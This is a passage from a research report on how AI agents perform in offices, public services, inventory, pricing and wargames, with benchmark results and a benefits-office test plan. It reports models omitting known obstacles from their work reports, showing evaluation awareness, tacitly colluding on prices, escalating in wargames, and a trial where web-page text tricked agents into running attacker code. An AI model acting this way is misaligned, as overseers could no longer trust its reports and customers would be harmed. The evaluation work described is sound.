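None of these cases shows how common agents are in any industry, and they offer no evidence about banks or energy companies, where an agent's authority over payments or equipment would matter most.

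### How often agents decide

| Use | Decision or task | Grade of authority | Stage | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil custom agents | Drafting reports, answering questions about rules | Advise | Routine, but many agents see little use | Officials, a user's review, Google |
| Maven | Choosing targets and weapons | Advise | Routine | Officials' statements |
| Pentagon classification project | Classifying and handling information | Unclear | Pilot | Press report of a memo |
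| Indo-Pacific targeting agents | Targeting | Unclear | Announced | CDAO |
| Dutch child benefit | Awarding the benefit | Act alone in most cases | Routine in 2014, conventional software | Academic study |
| MyCity | Answering businesses' questions | Advise | Public service | Academic study |
| Verint | Answering call-centre staff | Advise | Routine | Company engineers' paper |
| Kiro at Amazon Web Services | Changing working software | Act alone in the reported case | In use | Press report |
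| Wall Street Journal vending machine | Buying stock | Act alone | Experiment | Press report |

The language-model systems with the largest reported numbers of users or chats (GenAI.mil, Maven and Verint's service) all draft or advise. Of the two language-model agents that acted alone, one was an experiment and the other made the news because it went wrong. This list can't reliably show what share of systems act alone, because it draws heavily on one military and because routine uses, such as an agent that reorders stock every night, are unlikely to be reported. It does suggest that large user numbers are poor evidence that agents are making decisions.

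Many GenAI.mil agents can only give advice because they have no connection to email or to the systems where staff record decisions. This could change without much warning. If the Pentagon adds those connections, an assistant that now drafts supply requests could also submit them, using the same model and much the same instructions.

An agent that only advises can still determine much of what is decided, as with the summaries and rankings described earlier. The published counts of users, agents and sessions do not measure this influence. Measuring it would require data on how often people change or reject what the agents produce.

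## Do tests before deployment show how an agent will behave at work?

Buyers comparing agents usually start with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so buyers can compare systems under the same conditions. A high score predicts good work in a particular office mainly when the tasks closely resemble that office's work.

### What a score can tell a buyer

WorkBench, a typical example, simulates a workplace with a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. It sets 690 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or updating a customer's record. Software compares the final state of these databases with the correct one, so the agent may take any route to it. In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version, and Claude Fable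 5 completed 97.7%. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%.

A buyer can conclude from this that the best agents now handle short office tasks well, and can rule out some models, such as Mistral Small 4, which took a harmful action in 44% of tasks. The exact scores are less reliable. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. The simulated inbox holds 500 emails, far fewer than most real ones. The original answer key also contained mistakes, and correcting them raised the same GPT-4 model's score from 49% to 57% in a rerun.

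Some of the remaining failures would matter in casework. In one task, a user asked the agent to check whether a colleague had overdue work and, if so, to book a meeting. Two items were due that day, so nothing was overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway. A similar mistake about a date could lead a benefits office to reduce an allowance a month too early.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. WorkBench has reasonable construct validity as a test of short, clearly stated office tasks. It would have very little as a test of deciding benefit claims, because it includes no law to interpret and no claimant to question.

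### Six criteria for public-sector tests

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm and colleagues asked what a benchmark would need to guide a public body. They first chose seven theories of public administration and automation that were widely cited, relevant to public bodies and distinct from one another. One describes street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Several treat work as tasks that combine into larger processes. Studies of past failures, including the Dutch benefits affair, also found that designers had focused on the moment of decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

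The researchers derived six criteria from these theories. Three concern the tasks, which should form a connected process, be realistic, and either occur in the public sector or be subject to the same requirements. The process should be connected because errors carry over from one step to the next. An agent that misreads a payslip will also calculate the wrong allowance and write the wrong letter. Separate tests of reading, arithmetic and writing would not reveal this. The other three criteria are that the benchmark should report overall performance, cost and fairness. Fairness here means comparing results between groups of people, such as speakers of different languages.

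The researchers then searched a preprint server and the proceedings of major conferences for papers on agent benchmarks. They give the total as 1,304 papers in one place and 1,312 in another. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify the papers. To check it, they labelled 54 papers themselves and revised the model's instructions until its labels were acceptably close to their own.

The final analysis started from 640 papers, of which 518 tested agents. Of these, 308 used realistic tasks, and 94 of the 308 connected the tasks into a process. Only eight of the 94 were relevant to the public sector, and none of the eight reported both cost and fairness. They covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so none tested the work of a benefits office.

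The model classified 27% of papers as testing a connected process, while the human labellers accepted only 9%. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that such overcounting does not threaten their conclusion, because a stricter count would leave even fewer benchmarks. But the model marked fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the labellers did (15% against 24%), so it may have missed some suitable tests. The conclusion is still fairly safe, since the model found only one paper among the 518, from any sector, that reported both cost and fairness. About a fifth reported cost and 2% reported fairness.

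### Could any single benchmark meet all six?

One could object that no benchmark could meet these criteria, because courts, tax offices and hospitals do different work under different rules. The meaning of fairness also varies. Equal error rates between groups may suit the screening of job applications, while in medical diagnosis it may matter more that every group receives a minimum standard. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how much effort such a benchmark would take or whether anyone could build it. If nobody could, the finding that none exists would be weak evidence about the quality of current tests.

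This is a good argument against expecting one benchmark to cover the whole public sector, but the criteria do not require that. A benchmark could cover only changes to a housing allowance. It could follow each case from the payslip to the letter, use realistic files, record the cost and compare errors between claimants who write in different languages. None of this needs new technology, and recording the cost mostly means adding up the model charges.

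A buyer could sensibly combine several benchmarks that each meet some of the criteria, but gaps would remain. The cost of a programming task is a poor guide to the cost of a benefit case, and a fairness result for job applications does not show whether an agent misreads migrant workers' payslips more often than other people's. The researchers suggest treating the criteria as a scale, on which a benchmark that meets more of them provides stronger evidence. Published scores can then help a public body choose which agents to test, but not decide that one is ready.

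### Agents among public-service files

Kozachek and Srivastava came closer to an office's own conditions in *Read and Ignore*. They built four sets of files, for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's quarterly ward plan, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each set contained records, procedures, a schedule and notes on the people involved, and a specialist in the field checked that it was plausible. They also included problems for the agent to work on, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. The records always contained the correct solution, so the researchers could check the agent's work against it.

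Ten models worked in these files under four instructions. Three were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth was to write a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Each model ran 15 times for every combination of the four scenarios and four instructions, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. The researchers later added 600 runs with an instruction closer to what a busy manager might say, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing."

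| Instruction | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced work |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files…" (nine of the ten models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The agents nearly always read the records but seldom did anything with them when given open instructions, and this pattern reversed when they were given an explicit task. The low reading rate with the explicit task may be partly due to its wording, because an agent could arguably summarise "the files in the directory" from their names and the introductory file alone.

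"Produced work" counts even an empty file, so the researchers also examined what the agents had written. In the open-ended runs, 80.3% wrote nothing and continued until they reached a limit, and another 2.7% read the records and stopped. Another 9.3% wrote something specific that agreed with the records, while 6.3% wrote generic filler. The remaining 1.4% produced a file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure.

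Models varied widely around that low average. Claude Sonnet 4 contradicted the records in 13.3% of its open-ended runs. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 35% of the runs in which it was told to see what needed doing. But Sonnet 4.5 also did by far the most useful work, tackling at least one of the problems in 87% of those runs, compared with 3.1% for the other nine models. Several models avoided errors by writing nothing, so a buyer who counts only errors would favour an agent that does no work.

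The researchers' own university faced a similar choice when it needed an assistant to advise on admissions. Data-protection requirements and a preference for open-weight models narrowed the options to European models such as Apertus-8B and Mistral Small. The university treated contradictions, invalid actions and attempts to go beyond the permitted workspace as failures, and filler as a drawback. It chose Mistral Small, which wrote very little without an explicit task but never contradicted the records. That seems reasonable for an assistant that only has to answer questions, but it would be a bad choice for an agent that must notice overdue reviews without being asked.

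The percentages will soon be out of date, because most of the models were small or old. The files were also static, so no colleague replied and no new document arrived. This makes an agent designed to respond to events look passive. The agents also had no way to ask questions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the model's output stated that it needed an instruction, and the study counted this as inaction, although asking is often right in an office. Rates also changed with small differences in wording. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced work in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the phrasing and the scenario.

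The test method should stay useful longer than the scores. Testing one model on one scenario cost about $3 and took about two hours, and an office can repeat the test on a redacted copy of its own files. Kozachek and Srivastava also compared their results with runs in an almost empty workspace. The models ranked similarly for how often they produced something (a correlation of 0.79), but the rankings for how often they read the files were barely related (0.19). An office that needs to know whether an agent will read its files therefore has to include files in the test.

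### Current scores on business tasks

Several benchmarks from 2026 set longer and harder tasks than WorkBench, and agents score lower on them. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent has to search 789 documents, some of them out of date, find the right functions among 601, and question a simulated customer. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. Claude ran each task only once, so its score is 32 out of 50. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, which is too wide to show which model is better.

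An agent passes a BizAgentBench task only if it reaches the goal and follows the rules throughout. For example, if an account holding $60 must never fall below $20, an agent that pays out $60 fails even if a later refund restores the balance. The two leading models rarely broke rules, and most of their failures came from not reaching the goal. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, broke rules more often. It reached the goal in 63 of 150 runs but broke a rule in 14 of those. A test that checked only the final result would have counted all 63 as successes.

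The researchers also examined where one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had difficulty. Its success rate rose from 43.3% of runs to 50.0% when they gave it the correct policy documents at the start, and to 70.0% when they instead gave it everything the customer knew. For this model, getting the facts from the customer was a bigger obstacle than finding the rules. The benefits office's agent faces the same difficulty, because it can easily find the income rule and still not ask how often the employer pays.

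Agents also have difficulty with conflicting records. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on eight questions about knowledge hidden in a company's information. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs in one harness and 15 of 24 in another, and GPT-6 Astra in 13 and 12. Across all the agents tested, only 7 of 36 runs were correct on a question where the sources gave conflicting amounts. Six of those seven were from Claude Fable 5.1, which got the question right every time, so a buyer should not assume that all current models share this weakness.

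*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests models on company data work and reports uncertainty carefully. Claude Opus 5.5 led the next three models by 8 to 10 points, but the test could not reliably rank those three. Scores also depended on the reasoning setting, and raising it from low to medium improved Opus's score by 17 points. A buyer who plans to save money by using the low setting should therefore not rely on a score from the highest one.

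Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 852 tasks in *EnterpriseClawBench* from records of real workplace sessions. They tested 32 combinations of model and harness on 120 of the tasks, which they had checked by hand. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1. The researchers did not release the tasks because the sessions contain confidential material. Outsiders therefore cannot check the tasks, but models are also less likely to have trained on the answers.

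| Test | Work it covers | Best reported result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench, as rerun by Styles and Miller | Short office tasks | 97.7% (Claude Fable 5) | Answers public since 2024 |
| BizAgentBench, by Zhao and colleagues | Payments-company procedures | 64.0% (Claude Opus 5) | 50 tasks, run once |
| *Era by Eon* | Questions about hidden company knowledge | 18 of 24 runs (Claude Fable 5.1) | Only eight questions |
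| EnterpriseClawBench, by Zhong and colleagues | Tasks from real workplace sessions | 0.663 (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | Older model, private data |

The tests used different models, so the results are not a ranking. But the gap between 98% and 64% comes mostly from differences in the kind of work tested, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either number. The scores are also rising. According to OpenAI, its GPT-6.2 Astra model scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

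### One success and many

An average score does not show whether an agent will succeed every time. If an agent succeeds in 90% of cases and the results are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is about 43% (0.9⁸). At that rate, an office that handles hundreds of cases a day should expect failures every day.

In practice, the results are rarely independent. Two agents might each succeed in 90% of cases. The first fails on all cases with four-weekly payslips, which make up a tenth of the total, and no others. The second fails at random. If the office runs the same case eight times, the first agent gives the same result each time, while the second has only a 43% chance of getting it right every time. The payslip problem is easier to find and fix, and the office can send those cases to an official in the meantime. But until somebody notices the problem, claimants paid every four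 weeks suffer all the errors.

Real agents seem to combine the two patterns. On BizAgentBench, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of single runs, but solved only 40.0% of the tasks in all three attempts. The second figure would have been about 23% if the tasks had been equally difficult and the results independent, and 61.3% if the agent had always repeated its first result. The figures also imply that on at least 16 of the 50 tasks, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. This inconsistency is itself a problem for a public body, which has to treat like cases alike.

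The most thorough recent study of the subject is by a group at Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when the wording changes or a tool fails.
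- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often it breaks a constraint, and how much harm follows.

The researchers ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of airline customer service. They measured consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate, and averaging over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. The researchers report accuracy separately because an agent that fails every run would still get a perfect consistency score.

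Researchers found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on general tasks. Models coped well with failing tools, but many still gave different results when the same request was reworded. Their stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on general tasks it was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. This weakens the common plan of letting an agent handle the cases where it reports high confidence and passing the rest to staff. In customer service, the most frequent violation was a wrong charge or refund.

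The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the strongest. Each benchmark used only one harness, and the customer-service results cover only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Consistency must rise as success rates approach 100%, because nearly all runs then have the same outcome, but scores on harder business tasks are still far from 100%. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An assistant that gets one draft in ten wrong may still save an official time, but that error rate is unacceptable if the output takes effect without review.

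### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the benefits office tests its agent on 300 cases and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases a year. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors in 300 cases, so a higher rate is unlikely. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without an error, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. To bring this limit down to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 cases without an error, and the agent could still make up to 100 errors a year.

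The calculation assumes that the 300 cases resemble the real workload. If staff choose clear, complete files because they are easier to mark, the result applies only to such files. The cases must also differ from one another. WorkBench generated its 690 tasks from 69 templates, so they contain less information than 690 unrelated tasks would. *Argo-Bench* allows for this by basing its uncertainty estimates on its 146 underlying scenarios rather than on the individual tasks.

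An office that wants to treat claimants equally has to test more cases from small groups than a random sample would contain. If one claimant in twenty is paid every four weeks, a random sample of 300 claimants includes about 15 of them. Even if the agent makes no errors in these 15 cases, it could still be wrong for up to 18% of the group. A good overall result can therefore hide a serious problem for a minority.

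### Obstacles the agent does not report

An official who approves an agent's work relies on the agent's account of what it did. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers and users intend). But the new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the company's summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An obstacle could be a missing file.

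In the benefits office, the agent might fail to open the second page of a payslip, estimate the missing figure, and submit a proposal without saying it had done so. The proposal would look complete to the official, who would have no reason to look for the page. The same models scored higher on professional tasks, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have seen an upgrade. The finding comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the rate in casework could be higher or lower.

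The company also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning output that indicates the model has identified the situation as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time for this reason, and regards similar scores on the alignment tests as a sign that developers are losing ground. Signs of awareness are a good reason to make test cases hard to distinguish from real ones, though they do not prove that the test results were wrong.

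### A test plan for the benefits office

The office's agent reads reports of changed income, calculates the new housing allowance and drafts a letter. An official must approve any change to the record. Before testing, the office should decide which errors are serious. These might include getting the amount wrong by more than €5 a month, using another claimant's file, trying to change the record without approval, and failing to report an obstacle. A clumsy sentence in a letter would be a minor error. If the office classifies errors only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to excuse them.

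| Part of the test | Cases and runs | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports | 300 random cases from the past year, run once | A serious error |
| Rare situations | 100 cases each of four-weekly pay, self-employment and lodgers, run once | A serious error |
| Repetition | 50 of the cases above, run five more times | Different amounts from the same documents |
| Equal treatment | 100 pairs with the same facts but a different name or language | A different amount, or a request for extra proof from only one of the pair |
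| Obstacles | 60 cases with a missing page, an unavailable register or expired guidance | A proposal that does not mention the problem |

Two officials should work out the correct result for each case separately and then discuss any differences, because the answer keys of published benchmarks have contained many mistakes. This work will be the main expense, since the plan needs answers for 760 different sets of facts, which would take about 250 hours of staff time at 20 minutes each. Running the model 1,110 times would cost around $400 at the price per task that Styles and Miller estimated for Claude Fable 5, though real files are longer and would cost more.

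The office should test the agent on a copy of the record system, with the harness, tools, permissions and settings the office intends to use. Claimants need realistic names and dates, because a file for "Test Person 1" would make the test obvious. For some cases, a member of staff should play the claimant and mention the pay period only if the agent asks. Staff who adjust the prompt should see only some of the cases. If they see all of them, they will adjust the prompt until the agent passes, and the result will no longer predict how it handles new cases.

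The office should check the agent's log as well as the final amount, to confirm that the agent opened the payslip, used the rule in force on the right date and entered the correct pay period. An agent that copies €1,550 into the monthly income field without checking the pay period will still produce the right allowance for a claimant who is paid monthly, so the error would go unnoticed in most cases. The office should also give a sample of the cases to officials who have not seen the answers, because it cannot tell whether an error rate of 2% is an improvement without knowing how often people make the same mistakes.

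If the agent makes no serious errors in the 300 ordinary cases, the office can reasonably let it draft proposals for approval. One serious error would raise the highest plausible rate of such errors from 1% to about 1.6%, which may still be acceptable for drafts if an official checks the payslip. Neither result would justify letting the agent change payments by itself. The office would need thousands of cases for that, and could collect them by running the agent alongside normal work without permission to change anything.

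Repeated failures in one rare situation need a narrower remedy. If the agent misreads self-employed claimants' accounts but handles payslips well, the harness can send every self-employed case to an official. The other failures in the table are harder to contain because they could affect any claim. If the agent gives different amounts for the same documents, or hides a missing page, the office should fix the problem and repeat the test with new cases before it proceeds.

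The office should run the test again whenever the vendor replaces the model or staff make a substantial change to the prompt or tools. It can reuse most of the answers if the rules have not changed, but each time it should replace some cases with randomly chosen recent ones so that the test does not become fitted to the old model's mistakes.

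## How well do agents decide in trials and in real use?

The benefits office can mark its agent's proposals right or wrong because the rules fix the amount. Many operational decisions have no known right answer at the time. A shop that orders 200 newspapers in the morning finds out only in the evening whether that was too many. Researchers therefore compare agents' decisions with those of a formula or of people, or measure the results over many simulated days.

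### How much to stock

Economists call the shop's difficulty the newsvendor problem. Suppose an item sells for 12 francs and costs 3, unsold items are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. One more item is worth ordering if its chance of selling is at least 25%, because 25% of 12 francs covers the 3-franc cost. Demand reaches 225 about a quarter of the time, so the best order is 225. If the item costs 9 francs, it needs a 75% chance of selling, and the best order falls to 75. In general, for price *p* and cost *c*, the best order is the quantity that covers demand with probability (*p* − *c*)/*p*.

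In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to three language models. Each model placed orders for 15 rounds, with feedback on sales and profit after each round, and they repeated the experiment ten times. They compared the results with those of a well-known 2000 experiment on people.

| Average order | Item costs 3 | Item costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
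| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

All the orders are too close to 150, the average demand. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, notes that people tend to start from either the average demand or the most recent demand and then adjust too little. But the people in the table at least ordered a good deal less when the cost tripled, while GPT-4 ordered only seven fewer items.

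The two mistakes have very different costs. With the cheap item, an order of 182 earns an average of about 979 francs, only 4% less than the best order. With the expensive item, an order of 175 loses an average of about 84 francs, whereas the best order would earn 114. The models still deviated from the best order when the prompt included the formula. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as nearly optimal, but that holds mainly for a third pattern of demand, in which the best orders (165 and 135) were close to the middle anyway. All three models are now old, so the results are mostly useful as history.

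Newer models can do this work well. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 1,320 ordering problems, 600 of them built from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M. Each method's score was its profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over. A standard ordering formula scored 0.445, and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. The best method, which scored 0.538, gave the formula's recommendation to the model and used the model's output as the order.

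The average hides large differences between situations. When demand was steady, the formula scored 0.802 and the model 0.653, partly because the model treated random variation as a change in demand. When a quarter of the orders never arrived, the formula scored 0.154 and the model 0.353. The model could infer from the records that a delivery was lost, which the formula could not do. The model had also learned in training that swimwear sells in summer. A company whose forecasting software already handles seasons would presumably gain less.

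Like GPT-4, however, the model barely adjusted its stock to the cost of running out. Costs varied in the test, so that a shop should sometimes risk running out and at other times keep plenty in reserve. The model had stock left over in 74% of periods when running out was cheap and 76% when it was expensive. With the formula, that share rose from 47% to 60%.

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people played three of these problems. People who made each decision themselves after seeing both the formula's and the model's recommendations scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone and 0.466 for people who saw only the formula's recommendation. People who could only give the model general guidance every four periods scored 0.464, no better than the model alone. The benefit therefore seems to depend on people making each decision, which may be impractical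 for a company with thousands of products.

### A typhoon warning

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested much more recent models on a harder problem. The study simulated a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. A separate agent placed each company's orders every day, and all four agents used the same model. On day 11, a warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port on day 17. On day 15, an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port then either closed for three days or stayed open.

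The researchers ran each chain with and without the warnings. For comparison, they used a formula that sets orders to bring stock up to a fixed level and, after a warning, raises the importer's level by the expected shortage.

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather, compared with the formula | Extra units ordered when the risk rose to 70% | Effect of warnings on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
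| Formula | – | 14 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 13 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33 | +169 |

On average, the warnings raised the cost of every agent-run chain. Costs rose by about 7% with Opus and 16% with Sonnet, and both chains cost more under all ten demand patterns tested. The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance.

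Much of the damage came from companies other than the importer building up reserves. Only the importer depends directly on the port, but in three of the four chains the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, which drained the importer's stock before the port closed. The formula also lost money when the researchers made all four companies add a reserve. Each agent's order seemed sensible by itself (one retailer agent's stated reason was the need for "a small buffer"), and the problem appeared only in the chain as a whole.

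The agents might do better with other settings, since Joo and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to low and no agent could see another company's stock. Still, the two experiments suggest that it makes sense for an agent to look for events the formula does not cover, such as a lost delivery or a storm, while ordinary code sets a range for the order quantity. A buyer can then check any order from the agent that falls outside the range.

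### Prices that rise without an agreement

A pricing agent can perform well for its owner but badly for everyone else. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, they all charge about 1.33. If they acted as one monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and each would earn about two and a half times as much. But a firm that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns much more than they do in that round. High prices therefore tend to last only if each firm expects its rivals to respond to a cut.

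Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that LLM agents quickly raised prices above the competitive level on their own. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-term profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars. The agents could not communicate and did not know that their competitor was a machine. In a version of the paper updated in August 2026, the result also held for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

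Small changes to the instructions had large effects on prices. The agent set higher prices when the instructions repeated that it should focus on long-term profit than when they mentioned that a lower price could sell more. With the long-term profit instructions, the model also wrote about price wars more often in its reasoning. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially, so concern about price wars was at least part of the reason for the higher prices.

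Differences between real competitors may make high prices harder to sustain. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one of them had a short-term goal, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With three sellers the markup was 36%, but with five it was only 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the smaller one followed the larger one's price.

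Lee mixed models from four companies and found that variety alone does little to keep prices competitive. When all four firms used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms using GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because their prices rose above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly more competitive than single-model ones, although the market in which each firm used a different model was. Gemini usually led price increases, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and earned more. An investigator who looked only for the firm leading the increases would therefore miss the ones that profited most.

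The models tested were the cheapest from each company, set to minimal reasoning, and no new firm could enter the market. Evidence from real markets concerns older software. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both of two local competitors adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A company that judges its agent only by profit would have no reason to notice this problem. The later section on companies' legal duties discusses whether such pricing is illegal without an agreement.

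### Choices between patients and staff

Clinics have to balance conflicting aims, such as short waits for patients and little overtime for staff. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could set the weights for these aims. They gave three agents the roles of intake worker, care provider and scheduler. Each agent rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime from 1 to 9.

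The agents' first ratings were reasonable. All three rated overtime as more important when the description showed a clinic running late, and in all 12 comparisons each agent gave more weight to its own role's concern than the others did. After the agents exchanged scores for three rounds, this difference was clear in only three comparisons and had reversed in six. When they exchanged arguments as well as scores, it was clear in one and reversed in three. Averaging the first ratings would have preserved every role's emphasis.

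Such shifts can change the schedule. For a session with seven patients, one set of weights produced a schedule with 23 minutes of total waiting and 16 minutes of overtime, and another produced one with 50 minutes of waiting and 6 of overtime. A manager who saw that three "stakeholder" agents had agreed on the second schedule might wrongly conclude that it reflected patients' interests.

In a second experiment, agents chose between two plans for a hospital's minor injuries unit, one with shorter waits and the other with fewer opening hours. Qwen3.5-9B picked whichever plan came first in 86% to 90% of comparisons, depending on its role. When the researchers reversed the order, it chose the same plan in about a quarter of cases or fewer. In six of 30 further comparisons, it chose a plan that was worse on both measures. The larger Qwen3.5-27B never did this, but it picked the first plan in 69%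 to 82% of the main comparisons.

The models were small, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the hospital experiment, so stronger models may be much less affected. Boresta and colleagues also did not compare the agents with real patients or staff. An organisation can easily check for order effects by running each comparison in both orders and sending it to a person if the answer changes.

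### Two trials in public services

In August 2025 Singapore's government and Google began a trial of agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. Teo had announced in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that public agencies would get early access to Project Mariner, Google's tool for such agents. The trial lasted about four months and covered three uses, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the results.

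In the first, an agent checked government websites and found the inactive pages, filler text and wrong web addresses that testers had planted. In the second, agents tested the safety of chatbots in several languages, which saved a good deal of manual work but was "not entirely error free". In the third, an agent could guide citizens or social workers through applying for social assistance, which might reduce incomplete applications.

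The first result is the most convincing, because the testers knew which faults the agent should find. For social assistance, the agency's summary shows that the agent could complete the process, but it doesn't compare the agent with existing help or give an error rate, such as how often the agent missed a programme for which an applicant qualified. Google also took part in evaluating its own technology, which is another reason to wait for independent results.

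The trial also showed that text on a web page could trick an agent into unintended actions, including running an attacker's code, and that agents could leak personal data. Reading from screenshots may also be too inaccurate for pages dense with information. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore concludes that riskier actions may need approval in advance, while a person can review less risky ones afterwards if they are reversible and the citizen can seek redress.

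Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at professional judgement in a Canadian study, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. They worked with a large child-welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families under its supervision for too long. Caseworkers there write a plan for each family, with goals such as a father learning to control his anger, and record their visits and conversations in notes. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to find notes relevant to the goals, running it on local computers to protect the files, and labelled notes by hand to check its output.

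Llama 3.1 could help show whether a case was progressing or had departed from its plan. But it failed to detect developments that take social-work training to recognise, and these were the cases where staff most wanted help. For example, a note that a father attended six anger-management sessions is easy to match to a goal, but whether his children are still afraid of him is much harder to tell from the notes. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and a newer one might find more of these signs. The agency would still need experienced caseworkers to judge whether it had interpreted them correctly, because nobody can look up the right answer.

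### Wargames

Researchers cannot run controlled trials of decisions to go to war, so they use simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents act as the leaders of fictional countries. All five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none ever chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence.

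These results would be easier to interpret alongside results from people, who also take risks in games that they would avoid in life. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave national-security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices changed with the instructions.

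A simulation can show that one model escalates more than another under the same conditions, or that a change of wording alters a model's choices. A military can use such findings to reject a model or rewrite its instructions. But they cannot establish how likely escalation is in a real crisis, because researchers choose the available actions and the model may treat the scenario as fiction, where crises often end in war. Real leaders also have advisers, uncertain intelligence and time to wait. The military systems described earlier mostly help with narrower tasks, such as finding a target or choosing a weapon, and a game about national leaders provides little evidence of how often those systems make errors.

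### Four incidents

Incidents show how an error becomes harmful, but they cannot show how often agents fail, because successful work seldom makes the news. The cases below are among the better-documented from 2025 and 2026, and two appeared earlier in this report.

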